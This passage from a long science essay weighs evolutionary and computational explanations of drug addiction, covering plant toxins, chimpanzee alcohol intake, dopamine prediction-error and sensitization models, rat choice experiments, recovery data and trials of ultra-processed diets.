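They also argue that our ancestors must have met such poisons often, because we still have the enzymes to deal with them, mainly the cytochrome P450 family, which works mostly in the liver. Plants and animals have been on land together for about 400 million years, and over that time many of these enzymes came to specialize in breaking down plant chemicals. If the enzymes had stopped being useful to humans, harmful mutations would have built up in their genes. Geneticists examined 11 of these genes in 93 people from several ethnic groups and found that variation that alters the enzyme was only 27% as common as variation that does not, after adjusting for the number of places where each could occur. For four important enzymes, the figure was 8% or less. Selection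 has evidently been removing the harmful mutations.

These enzymes are good evidence that our ancestors were exposed to plant poisons. They are much weaker evidence of exposure to drugs, because they also break down the toxins in ordinary leaves and roots. Liver enzymes also don't show what reached the brain. If the liver destroyed most of each dose first, there may have been little selection for defences in the brain itself, and injecting a drug bypasses that first pass through the liver. Sullivan and colleagues mention that people with extra copies of a gene whose enzyme breaks down opiates are very common in Turkey, near the home of the opium poppy. That is suggestive, but ruling out coincidence would require checking many plants and many populations.

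Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'*, propose neurotoxin regulation as a solution to the paradox. Animals that eat plants cannot avoid poison entirely, so they keep their intake below a dangerous level. Some also use poisons against their own parasites. Tobacco hornworms, for instance, grow less well when they eat nicotine, but nicotine helps those carrying the larvae of a parasitic wasp because it harms the wasps more. Hagen and colleagues suggest that humans evolved to take small, controlled doses of plant poisons for similar reasons, mainly to fight parasitic worms. They compare this with our appetite for salt, which was also mysterious until physiologists found out what the body uses sodium for.

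The theory explains some facts about tobacco that are hard to explain with a simple hijack account. A first cigarette usually makes people feel sick rather than happy. As little as 0.6 mg of nicotine can cause sweating, nausea and palpitations in someone not used to it. Smokers also adjust how they smoke when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, which keeps the level in their blood roughly constant. They very rarely take a fatal overdose. Hagen and colleagues find this precision surprising in a mechanism that evolved to make us eat sugar in quantities of hundreds of grams.

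It may be less surprising than they think that smokers keep their nicotine intake fairly steady. Nausea discourages a smoker from taking too much and withdrawal from taking too little, which would keep intake steady without any mechanism that evolved for the purpose. The lethal adult dose they cite is 30 to 60 mg, but some toxicologists now think the true figure is several times higher, which would make the rarity of fatal overdoses easier to explain.

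The proposal about worms is ingenious but unproven. Farmers use nicotine and arecoline, the drug in betel nut, to deworm livestock, so these drugs might benefit humans too. But the proposal still needs evidence that people take more of them when they have worms. Sullivan and colleagues suggest testing this directly by curing people's infections and seeing whether they smoke less.

Sullivan and colleagues concede that heroin may be a true mismatch, since it might be far more pleasurable than any poison our ancestors could have found. They give this possibility little weight because few people use heroin. In the 2004 American survey they cite, heroin users were 0.2% of the population, while 34% had used tobacco in the past year. That is a fair reason not to base a theory of all drug use on heroin. But opioid overdoses kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, so if evolution gave us a mechanism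 for limiting our intake of plant poisons, it fails badly with opioids.

### Fermenting fruit

Alcohol does not fit the plant-defence explanation, because yeasts make it from the sugar in ripe fruit, which plants produce for animals to eat. In 2000 the biologist Robert Dudley proposed that our taste for alcohol comes from fruit-eating ancestors who encountered it every day, an idea he called the drunken monkey hypothesis. *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption* lists several ways alcohol might have helped them. Its smell could have guided them to ripe fruit, its taste might have stimulated their appetite, and it contains energy.

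For years nobody knew how much alcohol wild apes consume. Maro, Sandel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, measured the alcohol in about 500 ripe fruits of 20 species at one site in Uganda and one in Côte d'Ivoire. They weighted each species by the time chimpanzees spend eating it, and the average was 0.32% alcohol by weight in Uganda and 0.31% in Côte d'Ivoire. A female in Uganda eats about 4.3 kg of fruit a day, which would give her 13.6 g of alcohol. She weighs about 36 kg, so this is equivalent to 2.6 standard drinks a day for a 70 kg person.

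Chimpanzees eat over many hours, however, and *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* describes their alcohol intake as below the level that would intoxicate them. The intake estimate is rough, because it relies on earlier studies for the animals' weights and appetites, and its margin of error is large.

Maro, Byrne and colleagues (2026) provided more direct evidence in *Urinary concentrations of a direct ethanol metabolite indicate substantial ingestion*. They tested 20 urine samples from 19 chimpanzees for a substance that the body makes from alcohol, and 17 were positive at a threshold of 300 nanograms per millilitre. Ten of the 11 samples tested again at 500 nanograms were also positive. People usually reach that level after one or two drinks within a day, according to Smithsonian magazine. The chimpanzees had been eating mostly star apples with only 0.09% alcohol. At that strength, 4.5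 kg of fruit contains about 4 g of alcohol, less than half a standard drink, so the chimpanzees must have eaten a very large amount or found stronger fruit.

Our ancestors' bodies seem to have adapted to alcohol as well. An enzyme starts to break down alcohol in the gullet and stomach, and humans, chimpanzees and gorillas share a mutation that made this enzyme 40 times more efficient. Together with the evidence from fruit and urine, this makes it very likely that alcohol is an old part of our diet.

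But Dudley's hypothesis is about attraction to alcohol, and an enzyme that breaks alcohol down better would be just as useful to an ape that disliked it. Dudley says in *Boozy chimps fail urine test, confirm hotly debated theory* that nobody has yet shown any wild animal choosing fruit for its higher alcohol content. In the best attempt so far, *Dietary ethanol ingestion by free-ranging spider monkeys (Ateles geoffroyi)*, Campbell, Maro and colleagues (2022) collected half-eaten fruits that monkeys in Panama had dropped. The fruits typically contained 1–2% alcohol, but the monkeys had not eaten significantly more of those with more alcohol.

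Studies of captive animals support the hypothesis better. Slow lorises and aye-ayes, two small primates, preferred artificial nectar with more alcohol in it, up to 4 or 5%. Wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea use leaves to drink fermented palm sap from containers that villagers fix to the trees, and *Tools to tipple* reports that some showed signs of drunkenness. But the sap is also sweet, so it isn't clear that they come for the alcohol.

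### Who takes drugs, and when they start

Hagen and colleagues argue that age and sex differences in drug use can distinguish their regulation theory from the hijack account. Young children love sugar, so their reward systems work. If drugs simply hijack those systems, children should like drugs too, other things being equal. Under the regulation theory, children should avoid drugs, because poisons can damage a growing brain and a small body can tolerate less of them.

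Children do avoid drugs. In a survey of 85,052 users in many countries, hardly anyone had started before age 10, except to some extent with alcohol. Use then rose steeply from about 12, and almost everyone who would ever take a drug had done so by 20. Blood tests of 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10 support this. The tests measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Smokers usually have about 100 nanograms per millilitre, but 99.4% of the children had 10 or less. Second-hand smoke can explain levels that low, and 19% of the children lived with a smoker.

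Children seem to be protected from drugs mainly by their sense of taste. Adults also keep drugs away from them, but Hagen and colleagues point out that children hardly drink coffee, which no law forbids them. Yet children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, so they will readily take the drug when sugar hides the bitterness. At Bossou, too, chimpanzees of all ages drank the sweet palm sap. Both theories can accept that taste protects children, because the hijack account is about what a drug does after it reaches the brain, and a drug that a child spits out doesn't reach it.

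The evidence on sex is more mixed. Ancestral women spent much of their adult lives pregnant or breastfeeding, when a poison could also harm the child, so Hagen and colleagues expect women to be warier of drugs. Men smoke more than women in almost every country. The large survey found no place where women were significantly more likely than men to start using alcohol, tobacco, cannabis or cocaine. Some women hide their smoking, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. In a Korean study, tests showed that 13.9% of women smoked, more than twice the rate women reported, compared with 50.0% of men.

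Researchers who favour the hijack account have a harder time explaining why more men than women use drugs. Jill Becker and her colleagues argue that drugs affect females more strongly, and cite evidence that female rats learn to take cocaine faster and that women move more quickly from first use to dependence. One might then expect more women than men to use drugs. Becker and her colleagues attribute men's higher use to history and culture.

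Culture clearly affects the sex difference in drug use. The ratio of women's odds of starting a drug to men's ranged from about zero for tobacco in Nigeria to 0.8 for cannabis in France, where the difference was not statistically significant. For some drugs the gap is narrowing among younger people, far too quickly for evolution to be the cause. In the United States around 1900, more women than men used opioids. Hagen and colleagues can reply that contraception now lets women take drugs without risk to a fetus, but that makes their prediction harder to test in the countries with the best data. The sex difference gives their theory a little support, but the chimpanzees at Bossou showed no sex difference in how much alcohol they drank.

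### New substances, new doses

Much of this dispute comes from confusion over what is supposed to be new. The regulation theory is mainly an argument against the idea that the substances are new, a view Nesse did not hold. Hagen and colleagues accept that nicotine was new to most human ancestors, and say only that it belongs to an old class of poisons. The remaining disagreement is about dose, purity, speed and supply.

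| Drug | What our ancestors may have met | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | Ripe fruit, typically under 1% alcohol | Beer at about 5%, spirits at about 40%, bottles that keep for years |
| Nicotine | Other bitter plant poisons | Cheap cigarettes, available everywhere |
| Cocaine | Coca leaves, once people had reached South America | Purified powder and smokable crack |
| Opioids | Poppies, in some regions | Morphine, heroin and fentanyl; the syringe |

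Sullivan and colleagues dispute some of the right-hand column. They say that wild tobacco generally contains more nicotine than the tobacco in commercial cigarettes. People in traditional societies also knew how to release a drug from a plant and absorb it through the cheeks, which bypasses the liver, as injection does. Because these methods are simple, Sullivan and colleagues think it plausible that people have used them for more than 100,000 years. They may be right, but they offer no direct evidence that the methods are that old, and even 100,000 years of chewing leaves would not have prepared people for injected heroin.

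A 70 cl bottle of spirits contains about 220 g of alcohol, roughly what a chimpanzee gets from its fruit in two weeks. To get that much in an evening, the animal would have to eat nearly 70 kg of fruit, and its stomach would be full long before then. This limit is a good example of the natural dampening that Nesse had in mind, and distilling removes it without changing the molecule. *Reframing the science and policy of nicotine, illegal drugs and alcohol*, which gives the conclusions of the ALICE RAP research project, accepts that many drugs are not new to us but still recommends judging their risks by potency and exposure.

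How fast a drug reaches the brain may matter as much as the dose. Cigarette smoke carries nicotine to the brain within seconds, whereas a patch releases it through the skin over many hours, and few people become addicted to patches. Similarly, people in the Andes have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, apparently with much less compulsive use than among people who smoke crack. These comparisons are not conclusive, because most people who wear patches are trying to give up nicotine, and coca chewers differ from crack smokers in many other ways. A proper test would give people the same drug and vary only the speed of delivery, just as Horváth's team varied only the borders of the solar panels.

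## How drugs act on the systems that learn from reward

If fast drugs are more addictive than slow ones, a likely reason is that animals learn more readily from a reward that immediately follows an action. Learning might also explain why the heroin user's craving has lasted through thousands of doses, whereas gull chicks soon lost interest in the models they saw most. Most theories of how drugs affect learning give dopamine a central role and build on recordings that the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz made in monkeys.

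### What dopamine neurons respond to

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, describe a task in which a monkey touched a lever when a small light came on and then received a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons responded to the light rather than the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice should have come.

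Neurons that simply registered pleasure would presumably have gone on firing at the juice. The recordings fit a different quantity, the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Schultz and his colleagues took their version of it from temporal-difference learning, a method for training computer programs. The program gives each situation a value, V, which is the total reward it expects from then on, with distant rewards counting for less. When one situation follows another, the error is

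δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The program then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). If juice is worth 1 and the delay is short enough to ignore, so that γ = 1, the errors match the firing of the monkey's neurons:

| Event | r + V(next) − V(now) | Error | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 + 0 − 0 | 1 | Burst |
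| Light, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to come, after training | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Drop |

The light still produces an error after training because nothing tells the monkey when it will come on.

Many laboratories have since found the same pattern in other species and with other methods (reviewed in Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*). It is clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation. But some dopamine neurons behave quite differently, and even in the accumbens, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The simple theory predicts no such rise, though small changes to the theory can account for it.

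### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Addictive drugs raise dopamine chemically. Cocaine stops neurons from reabsorbing the dopamine they release, while heroin and nicotine act less directly. In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* that the brain treats this extra dopamine as a prediction error, a signal that a reward was better than expected. An animal stops learning about food once it expects the right amount, but a drug would keep producing this signal no matter how well the animal had learned to expect it.

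Redish calls the surge D and changes the formula to

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D)

Suppose that a meal and a dose of a drug each give a reward of 1, that neither leads to any later reward, and that the learner adds a tenth of each error to the value. The meal's value settles at 1. If the drug also produces a surge of D = 0.2, its value passes 1 after 18 uses and then rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 with each use, without limit.

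| Times used | Value of the meal | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 20.66 |

The unlimited climb in the drug's value depends on the "max" in the formula. If the surge were only added to the error, the value would settle at 1.2, and the drug would be no more dangerous than a slightly better meal. Beyond the fact that drugs release dopamine, Redish therefore has to assume that no expectation, however high, can bring the error below D.

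Redish's simulated user chooses between options in proportion to their values. With the numbers above, it would take the drug rather than the meal 73% of the time after 100 uses and 95% after 1,000. It would also become less sensitive to price. A price of 0.5 is always half the value of the meal, but it is 19% of the drug's value after 100 uses and about 2% after 1,000. This fits evidence that when a drug's price rises, people cut back, but less than they would for other goods.

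Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the drug's value grows for ever, because the brain adapts to drugs. He therefore also tried a version of the model in which every use of the drug makes all rewards 1% less effective. In the example above, the drug's value would then level off at about 2.6, while the meal's would shrink towards zero. The drug would still have the higher value, partly because other rewards had lost theirs.

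### Do drugs escape blocking?

Redish's model makes a prediction about an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and the experimenter then plays a sound along with the light before the food, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

*Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) reports blocking in monkeys' licking and in the responses of their dopamine neurons. The monkeys first learned that picture A meant juice and picture B meant none. The experimenters then showed A together with a new picture, X, and B together with another, Y, and gave juice after both pairs. X and Y had now preceded juice equally often. When the monkeys later saw X and Y alone, they typically licked for about a third of a second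 in expectation of juice after Y, but not at all after X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X.

An artificial burst of dopamine can prevent blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, and the rats then learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored because of blocking. If a drug causes such a burst every time it is taken, blocking should never prevent learning about drug cues.

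Panlilio and colleagues tested Redish's model with cocaine in 2007. Two groups of rats learned to give themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. One group heard a tone with each injection and the other did not. Both groups then received a tone and a light with every injection. Later, rats from the group with no earlier tone would press a lever to turn on the light, but rats that already knew the tone would not. The tone had blocked learning about the light, as happens with food. Redish's model rules out such blocking with cocaine.

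In 2010, Marks and colleagues reported another result that contradicts Redish's model. They trained rats to press two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should still have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive prediction error. Instead it lost value, as if the rats had expected more cocaine than they received.

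Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, accepts both results but suggests that the model may be true of a minority of animals. Most rats that take drugs stop when the downsides become large, and only a small proportion continue, much as only some human users become addicted. As evidence, he cites *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014), which reported blocking in rats that learned about food but not in those that learned about nicotine. Blocking was most clearly absent in the rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue.

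This is weak support. Even when nothing should have blocked learning about the second cue, the nicotine group learned so little about it that there was hardly any learning to block. Only seven rats counted as high responders, and they directed 91% of their presses at the lever that produced the first cue and 74% at the lever that produced the second. That drop is not statistically significant, but with seven animals a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. Redish also writes as if the same rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine, when each rat received only one of the two.

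Jaffe and colleagues argue more convincingly that cocaine may be a poor imitation of the prediction error, which seems to consist of bursts of dopamine-neuron firing. Cocaine makes released dopamine linger, but it also tends to reduce the firing of the neurons that release it, whereas nicotine makes them fire in bursts. Panlilio's result might therefore not apply to every drug.

Redish also predicted that experienced users would have two surges of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. This prediction has more support, since researchers have found both surges in rats taking cocaine, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. *Disordered gambling*, a review of behavioural addictions, describes the results in humans as more equivocal.

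### Comparing the same neurons

The most direct test so far used an opioid, which makes it more relevant to heroin. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, taught rats that one tone meant sugar water, a second meant an injection of the fast-acting opioid remifentanil, and a third meant nothing. If each dose had kept adding to the value of its tone, individual dopamine neurons should have responded far more strongly to that tone than to the sugar tone. In 21 neurons, they found no significant difference between the two responses.

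The rats did want the opioid more, since they would press a lever more times for it than for the sugar water. In another experiment, one cue meant water and a second meant the same amount of water plus remifentanil. The neurons again responded about equally to both cues, although the rats reacted more strongly to the drug cue.

In rats that had received remifentanil, the dopamine neurons nevertheless fired faster at rest and responded more strongly to sugar, to the tone that predicted sugar and even to the tone that predicted nothing. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that opioids make dopamine neurons more responsive to cues in general.

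One could defend Redish's model by pointing to timing, but the model would then be unable to explain heroin addiction. Remifentanil started to affect the neurons about ten seconds after the infusion and continued for tens of seconds, while sugar produced a response within a second. A surge that slow may not work as an error signal for a brief tone, but heroin's effect is not a sharp burst either.

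The evidence still supports the more modest claim that dopamine bursts can teach animals about cues and that drugs raise dopamine even when animals expect them. At least in typical animals, the evidence is against the idea that drugs always produce a prediction error that expectation cannot cancel.

### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that drugs increase wanting directly. Their theory, incentive sensitization, distinguishes wanting, or how strongly a reward attracts an animal, from how much the animal enjoys it. They argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system lastingly oversensitive in vulnerable people. Cues for the drug then attract them more and more, while the drug becomes no more enjoyable and may become less so.

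The distinction between wanting and liking is based on rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can measure enjoyment without making the animal work for a reward. Berridge and Robinson found that altering dopamine changed the rats' pursuit of rewards but not their expressions of pleasure, whereas altering the brain's own opioid signals did change the expressions. In people, too, the brain stimulation that patients were most eager to repeat was not always the most pleasant.

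Berridge also doubts that animals need dopamine to learn about rewards. Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, describes Berridge's evidence that mice genetically unable to make dopamine seem to learn normally. This is hard to reconcile with the view that dopamine is the brain's only teaching signal for reward, although Steinberg's experiment shows that extra dopamine can cause learning. Dopamine may well affect both learning and wanting.

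Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) turned the theory into a mathematical model in which wanting depends on what the animal has learned and on the current state of its brain. In the simplest case, a factor κ multiplies the reward that a cue predicts. Normally κ is 1. If sensitization raises it to 3, a cue that predicts a reward of 1 attracts the animal as if it predicted a reward of 3. The animal still predicts a reward of 1, and would enjoy eating or drinking it no more than before.

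In Redish's model, a cue gains a little value with each dose, whereas in Zhang's its value can jump as soon as the brain's state changes, without any new experience of the reward. A similar jump happens with salt. Berridge's group taught rats that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty squirt in the mouth, and the rats avoided the cue. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives, the rats approached the cue at once, before they had tasted the salt again.

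Robinson and Berridge reviewed the evidence in 2025, thirty years after they proposed the theory. It includes cases of people with Parkinson's disease who begin to gamble compulsively, or to take too much of their medicine, while on drugs that boost dopamine. Few of them had such problems before, which suggests that the drugs are the cause.

Robinson and Berridge's theory fits people who keep taking a drug they say they no longer enjoy. Lehmann's results partly support it. Opioids made the dopamine system more sensitive, as the theory predicts, but not only to drug cues. If every cue attracted heroin users more strongly, they should also want food and company more, but they seem to want them less. The theory therefore needs an explanation for why users want only heroin more, which Lehmann's recordings of neurons don't provide.

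### Reward as the relief of a need

Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, but in Redish's formula a given dose or meal has a fixed reward. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which reward is the amount by which an action reduces a bodily need. An animal keeps some internal quantity, h, near a set-point, h*. The need grows as h moves away from h*, and in a simple version of the theory it equals (h* − h)².

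Suppose that the set-point is 10 and that a meal raises h by 2. When h is 4, the meal reduces the need from 36 to 16, a reward of 20. When h is 8, the same meal reduces the need from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. When h is 10, the meal takes it past the set-point and creates a need of 4, so the reward is −4 and the animal is better off not eating. The animal still learns by the ordinary rule, but the reward it learns from depends on the state of its body.

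In 2017 Keramati, Gutkin and colleagues applied the theory to cocaine. In their model, cocaine quickly corrects a shortfall in some internal quantity, h, but regular use slowly raises the set-point. If the set-point has moved from 10 to 14, an animal at 10 has a need of 16 instead of 0, and a dose that raises h by 2 brings a reward of 12 instead of −4. The animal takes more, which raises the set-point further. Rats' intake likewise escalates over several weeks when they can get cocaine for several hours a day instead of one.

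The model also explains some behaviour that Redish's does not. When experimenters reduce the size of each dose, rats press more often, which keeps the level of cocaine in their bodies roughly constant. Smokers do something similar with nicotine. Redish now thinks that a model of this type may describe animals that are not addicted well, and that addiction may be something else.

The main weakness of the set-point model is that nobody knows exactly what internal quantity cocaine is supposed to correct. A theorist can therefore explain a rise in drug use by saying that the set-point must have gone up. Relapse is also a problem. Heroin withdrawal is mostly over within a week or two, yet people return to heroin years later, so the model has to assume that the set-point stays high long after the body seems to have recovered.

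### Rats that turn down cocaine

In all these models, the drug gains more and more control over the user. But laboratory animals usually have nothing else to do. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, working in Serge Ahmed's laboratory in Bordeaux, let rats choose between a lever that delivered an injection of cocaine and one that delivered water sweetened with saccharin. About 94% of them preferred the sweet water, and neither higher doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference.

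Redish points out that in other tests rats will do more work for cocaine than for saccharin, the opposite of the preference they show when choosing between levers. In a typical test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the next, then four times, and so on until it gives up. He thinks that repeated pressing engages a brain system for habits, while a choice between levers engages one for planning, and that the two systems value cocaine differently.

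A standard test can distinguish habit from planning. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for cheese, then makes cheese repellent by pairing it with a substance that causes nausea. A rat that is planning stops pressing because it expects the lever to produce cheese, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing. Several drugs seem to speed up the shift from planning to habit, and some researchers believe this is how addiction develops. But a heroin user who finds a new dealer when his usual one is away is not acting from habit. Redish makes the same point about an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs.

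Social contact also competes with drugs as a reward. Marco Venniro and colleagues found in 2018 that rats almost always chose a minute with another rat over heroin or methamphetamine, even after long drug use. In later work with cocaine, the preference depended on how long the rats had to wait for company and how hard they had to work for it. The finding matters for interpreting earlier experiments, in which rats typically lived and took drugs alone.

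The mouse experiment in *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression of Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference* measured how quickly an attraction to cocaine or to company can replace the other, though it did not offer a direct choice between them. Mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine lost that preference after four 15-minute meetings with another mouse in a different place. Four more cocaine sessions restored it. The preference for the cocaine place was therefore no harder to reverse than the preference for the place with company, but these mice had far less experience of cocaine than an addicted person has.

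These experiments count against the idea that drugs overwhelm every other reward, but they do not refute Redish's 2004 model, which has always allowed a large enough alternative reward to win. A minority of rats, however, choose cocaine over the sweet alternative and will cross an electrified floor to reach the drug. If addicted people resemble this minority, the behaviour of the other 94% is better evidence about why most drug users do not become addicted than about addiction itself.

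### People who stop

Many people who become addicted recover. The best-known example is the American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. The sociologist Lee Robins followed a large group of them after they came home and found that only about one in eight of those addicted in Vietnam became addicted again within three years. They had left behind the cheap heroin, the danger and most of the people they took it with. In a large American survey, half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine had recovered within about five years of becoming dependent. The figure was about fourteen years for alcohol and about twenty-six for nicotine.

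Surveys miss people who are in prison or dead, so their figures make the outlook for a man who has injected heroin for ten years seem better than it is. In a study that followed 581 male heroin users in California for 33 years, nearly half had died by the end.

Treatments that reward people for staying off drugs provide better evidence that people with addictions can still choose. In a trial that the psychologist Nancy Petry led in eight American clinics, 415 users of cocaine or methamphetamine received ordinary counselling, and half of them could also draw slips from a bowl whenever they tested negative. Many slips offered only praise, most of the others won small prizes, and a very few won prizes worth about $100. About 19% of those who could win prizes stayed off drugs for the full twelve weeks, compared with 5% of those who received only counselling. The prizes came to around $200 a person,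 much less than a drug habit costs.

Prizes for abstinence would not work on people who had no control over their drug use. But four out of five people offered them did not manage twelve weeks of abstinence, so the control is limited. Redish's 2004 model allows for both some control and its limits. It also predicts that rewards for abstinence work best early, before the drug's value has grown too high.

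People can also keep choosing a drug while sincerely wanting to stop. Humans and other animals tend to value a delayed reward at about 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, a dose is worth 5, and refusing it brings a benefit worth 10 three days later. Ten days before the dose is available, it is worth 5/11, or 0.45, and refusing it is worth 10/14, or 0.71, so the user resolves to refuse. When the dose is in front of him, it is worth 5 and refusing is worth 10/4, or 2.5, so he takes it, and he may resolve to refuse again the next day. Addicted people tend to discount the future more steeply than others, and some evidence suggests that helping them imagine future events vividly reduces both the discounting and the drug use.

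Many neuroscientists think these facts are compatible with addiction being a brain disease. Markus Heilig and colleagues defended that view in 2021, in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*. In response to the remission figures, they argue that people recover from plenty of diseases without treatment, and that surveys with broad criteria include many mild cases. They also argue that a brain disease doesn't have to abolish choice, and may only make some choices much more likely.

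Heilig's group has also found a physical difference in rats that choose a drug. When they offered rats alcohol or a sweet drink, about 15% preferred the alcohol. These rats made less of a protein that clears the calming chemical GABA from part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. When the researchers lowered the protein in rats that had preferred the sweet drink, those rats began to choose alcohol. Because the researchers changed the protein directly, this is strong evidence that low levels of it cause the preference. However, the finding concerns only alcohol in rats, and the rats that preferred alcohol may have had low levels before their first drink.

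Levy grants that the dopamine system of an addicted person may be faulty but rejects the term "brain disease", which he reserves for faults that would impair a person in almost any surroundings society could reasonably provide. The case of the returning soldiers suggests that surroundings matter a great deal. *Rethinking computational models of addiction*, a 2025 critique, makes a related criticism of models such as Redish's, which describe addiction as a compulsion caused by faulty dopamine signals and leave out much of the user's life.

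### Where the fault would lie

Each account implies that something different has gone wrong in the heroin user's brain. Whether any of these changes is a malfunction depends on what the affected parts of the brain are for.

| Account | What has gone wrong | What still works as before |
|---|---|---|
| Redish's 2004 model | The input to learning: the drug adds a false error | The rule that turns errors into values |
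| Faster shift to habit | The learning rule: habits form too quickly | The ability to plan, though it has less influence |
| Incentive sensitization | The step from learned value to wanting | Learning and enjoyment |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | The set-point, and so how rewarding the drug is | The learning rule |
| Addiction as choice | Only the learned value, which favours a quick reward over later harm | Learning, wanting and choosing |

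In Redish's model, the learning rule processes the false error signals a drug produces in the same way as true ones, so the rule works correctly even though the result is wrong. If sensitization or a raised set-point is responsible, the brain itself has changed, and the change may remain after the drug has gone.

Redish no longer thinks one of these accounts must be right for everyone. In 2008 he and his colleagues argued that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and that doctors would need specially designed tests to find out which ones apply to a given patient. A man whose set-point has risen might do well on methadone, which supplies a steady opioid. For someone who has only learned to value heroin too highly, a better alternative might be enough, as it was for most of the soldiers who came home.

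## Compulsive eating and gambling: harm without a drug of abuse

The dopamine theories of addiction start from a drug's chemical action on the brain. Some people eat or gamble to their own harm without taking any such drug. Their cases help show how much of a heroin user's trouble comes from the chemistry of heroin.

Food also differs from heroin because appetite evolved partly to obtain sugar and fat. Someone who eats six doughnuts does obtain them, but gets far too much of both.

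### Trials with unlimited food

Ultra-processed foods are factory products, such as sweets and most breakfast cereals, that combine extracted starches, oils and proteins with additives few people keep at home. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first randomized trial of these foods. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results on the two diets. The researchers served people about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals served on the two diets had the same calories and similar amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

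People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, even though they rated the two diets about equally pleasant. They gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

But the diets differed in more than processing. To match the fibre, the researchers dissolved supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Not counting the drinks, those meals contained about 85% more calories per gram than those on the other diet, and people ate them faster. Nestle (2024), in *Ultra-processed foods and calories*, reports that a Japanese trial found an even larger difference of 813 calories a day, which its researchers attributed to less chewing. But that trial had only nine participants, and Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, points out that they got less fibre on the ultra-processed diet.

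Hall's group then ran a second trial to find out which differences mattered. It compared four diets for a week each, and varied both the calories per gram and the share of "hyperpalatable" foods, which exceed set limits for fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. Hall (2024), in *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, gave interim results for 18 of the 36 participants:

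| Diet | Calories per gram, without drinks | Calories from hyperpalatable foods | Extra calories eaten a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | – |
| Ultra-processed, low in both | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, dense only | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, high in both | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |

The last column adds up the differences between neighbouring diets on Hall's slides. Nestle takes one of these, 630 calories, as the gap between the two ultra-processed diets at the extremes, but that would make the figures inconsistent. Most of the overeating came with the rise in calories per gram. The 170-calorie difference between the first two diets could be due to chance. In IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, an interview in a food technologists' magazine, Hall says the finished trial confirmed the main result. Reducing both features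 prevented overeating on a diet that was still 80% ultra-processed.

Texture also affects how much people eat. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed. They ate 369 fewer calories a day on the diet whose textures made them eat more slowly. That diet also got less of its energy from fat (22% against 33%), so texture may not explain the whole difference.

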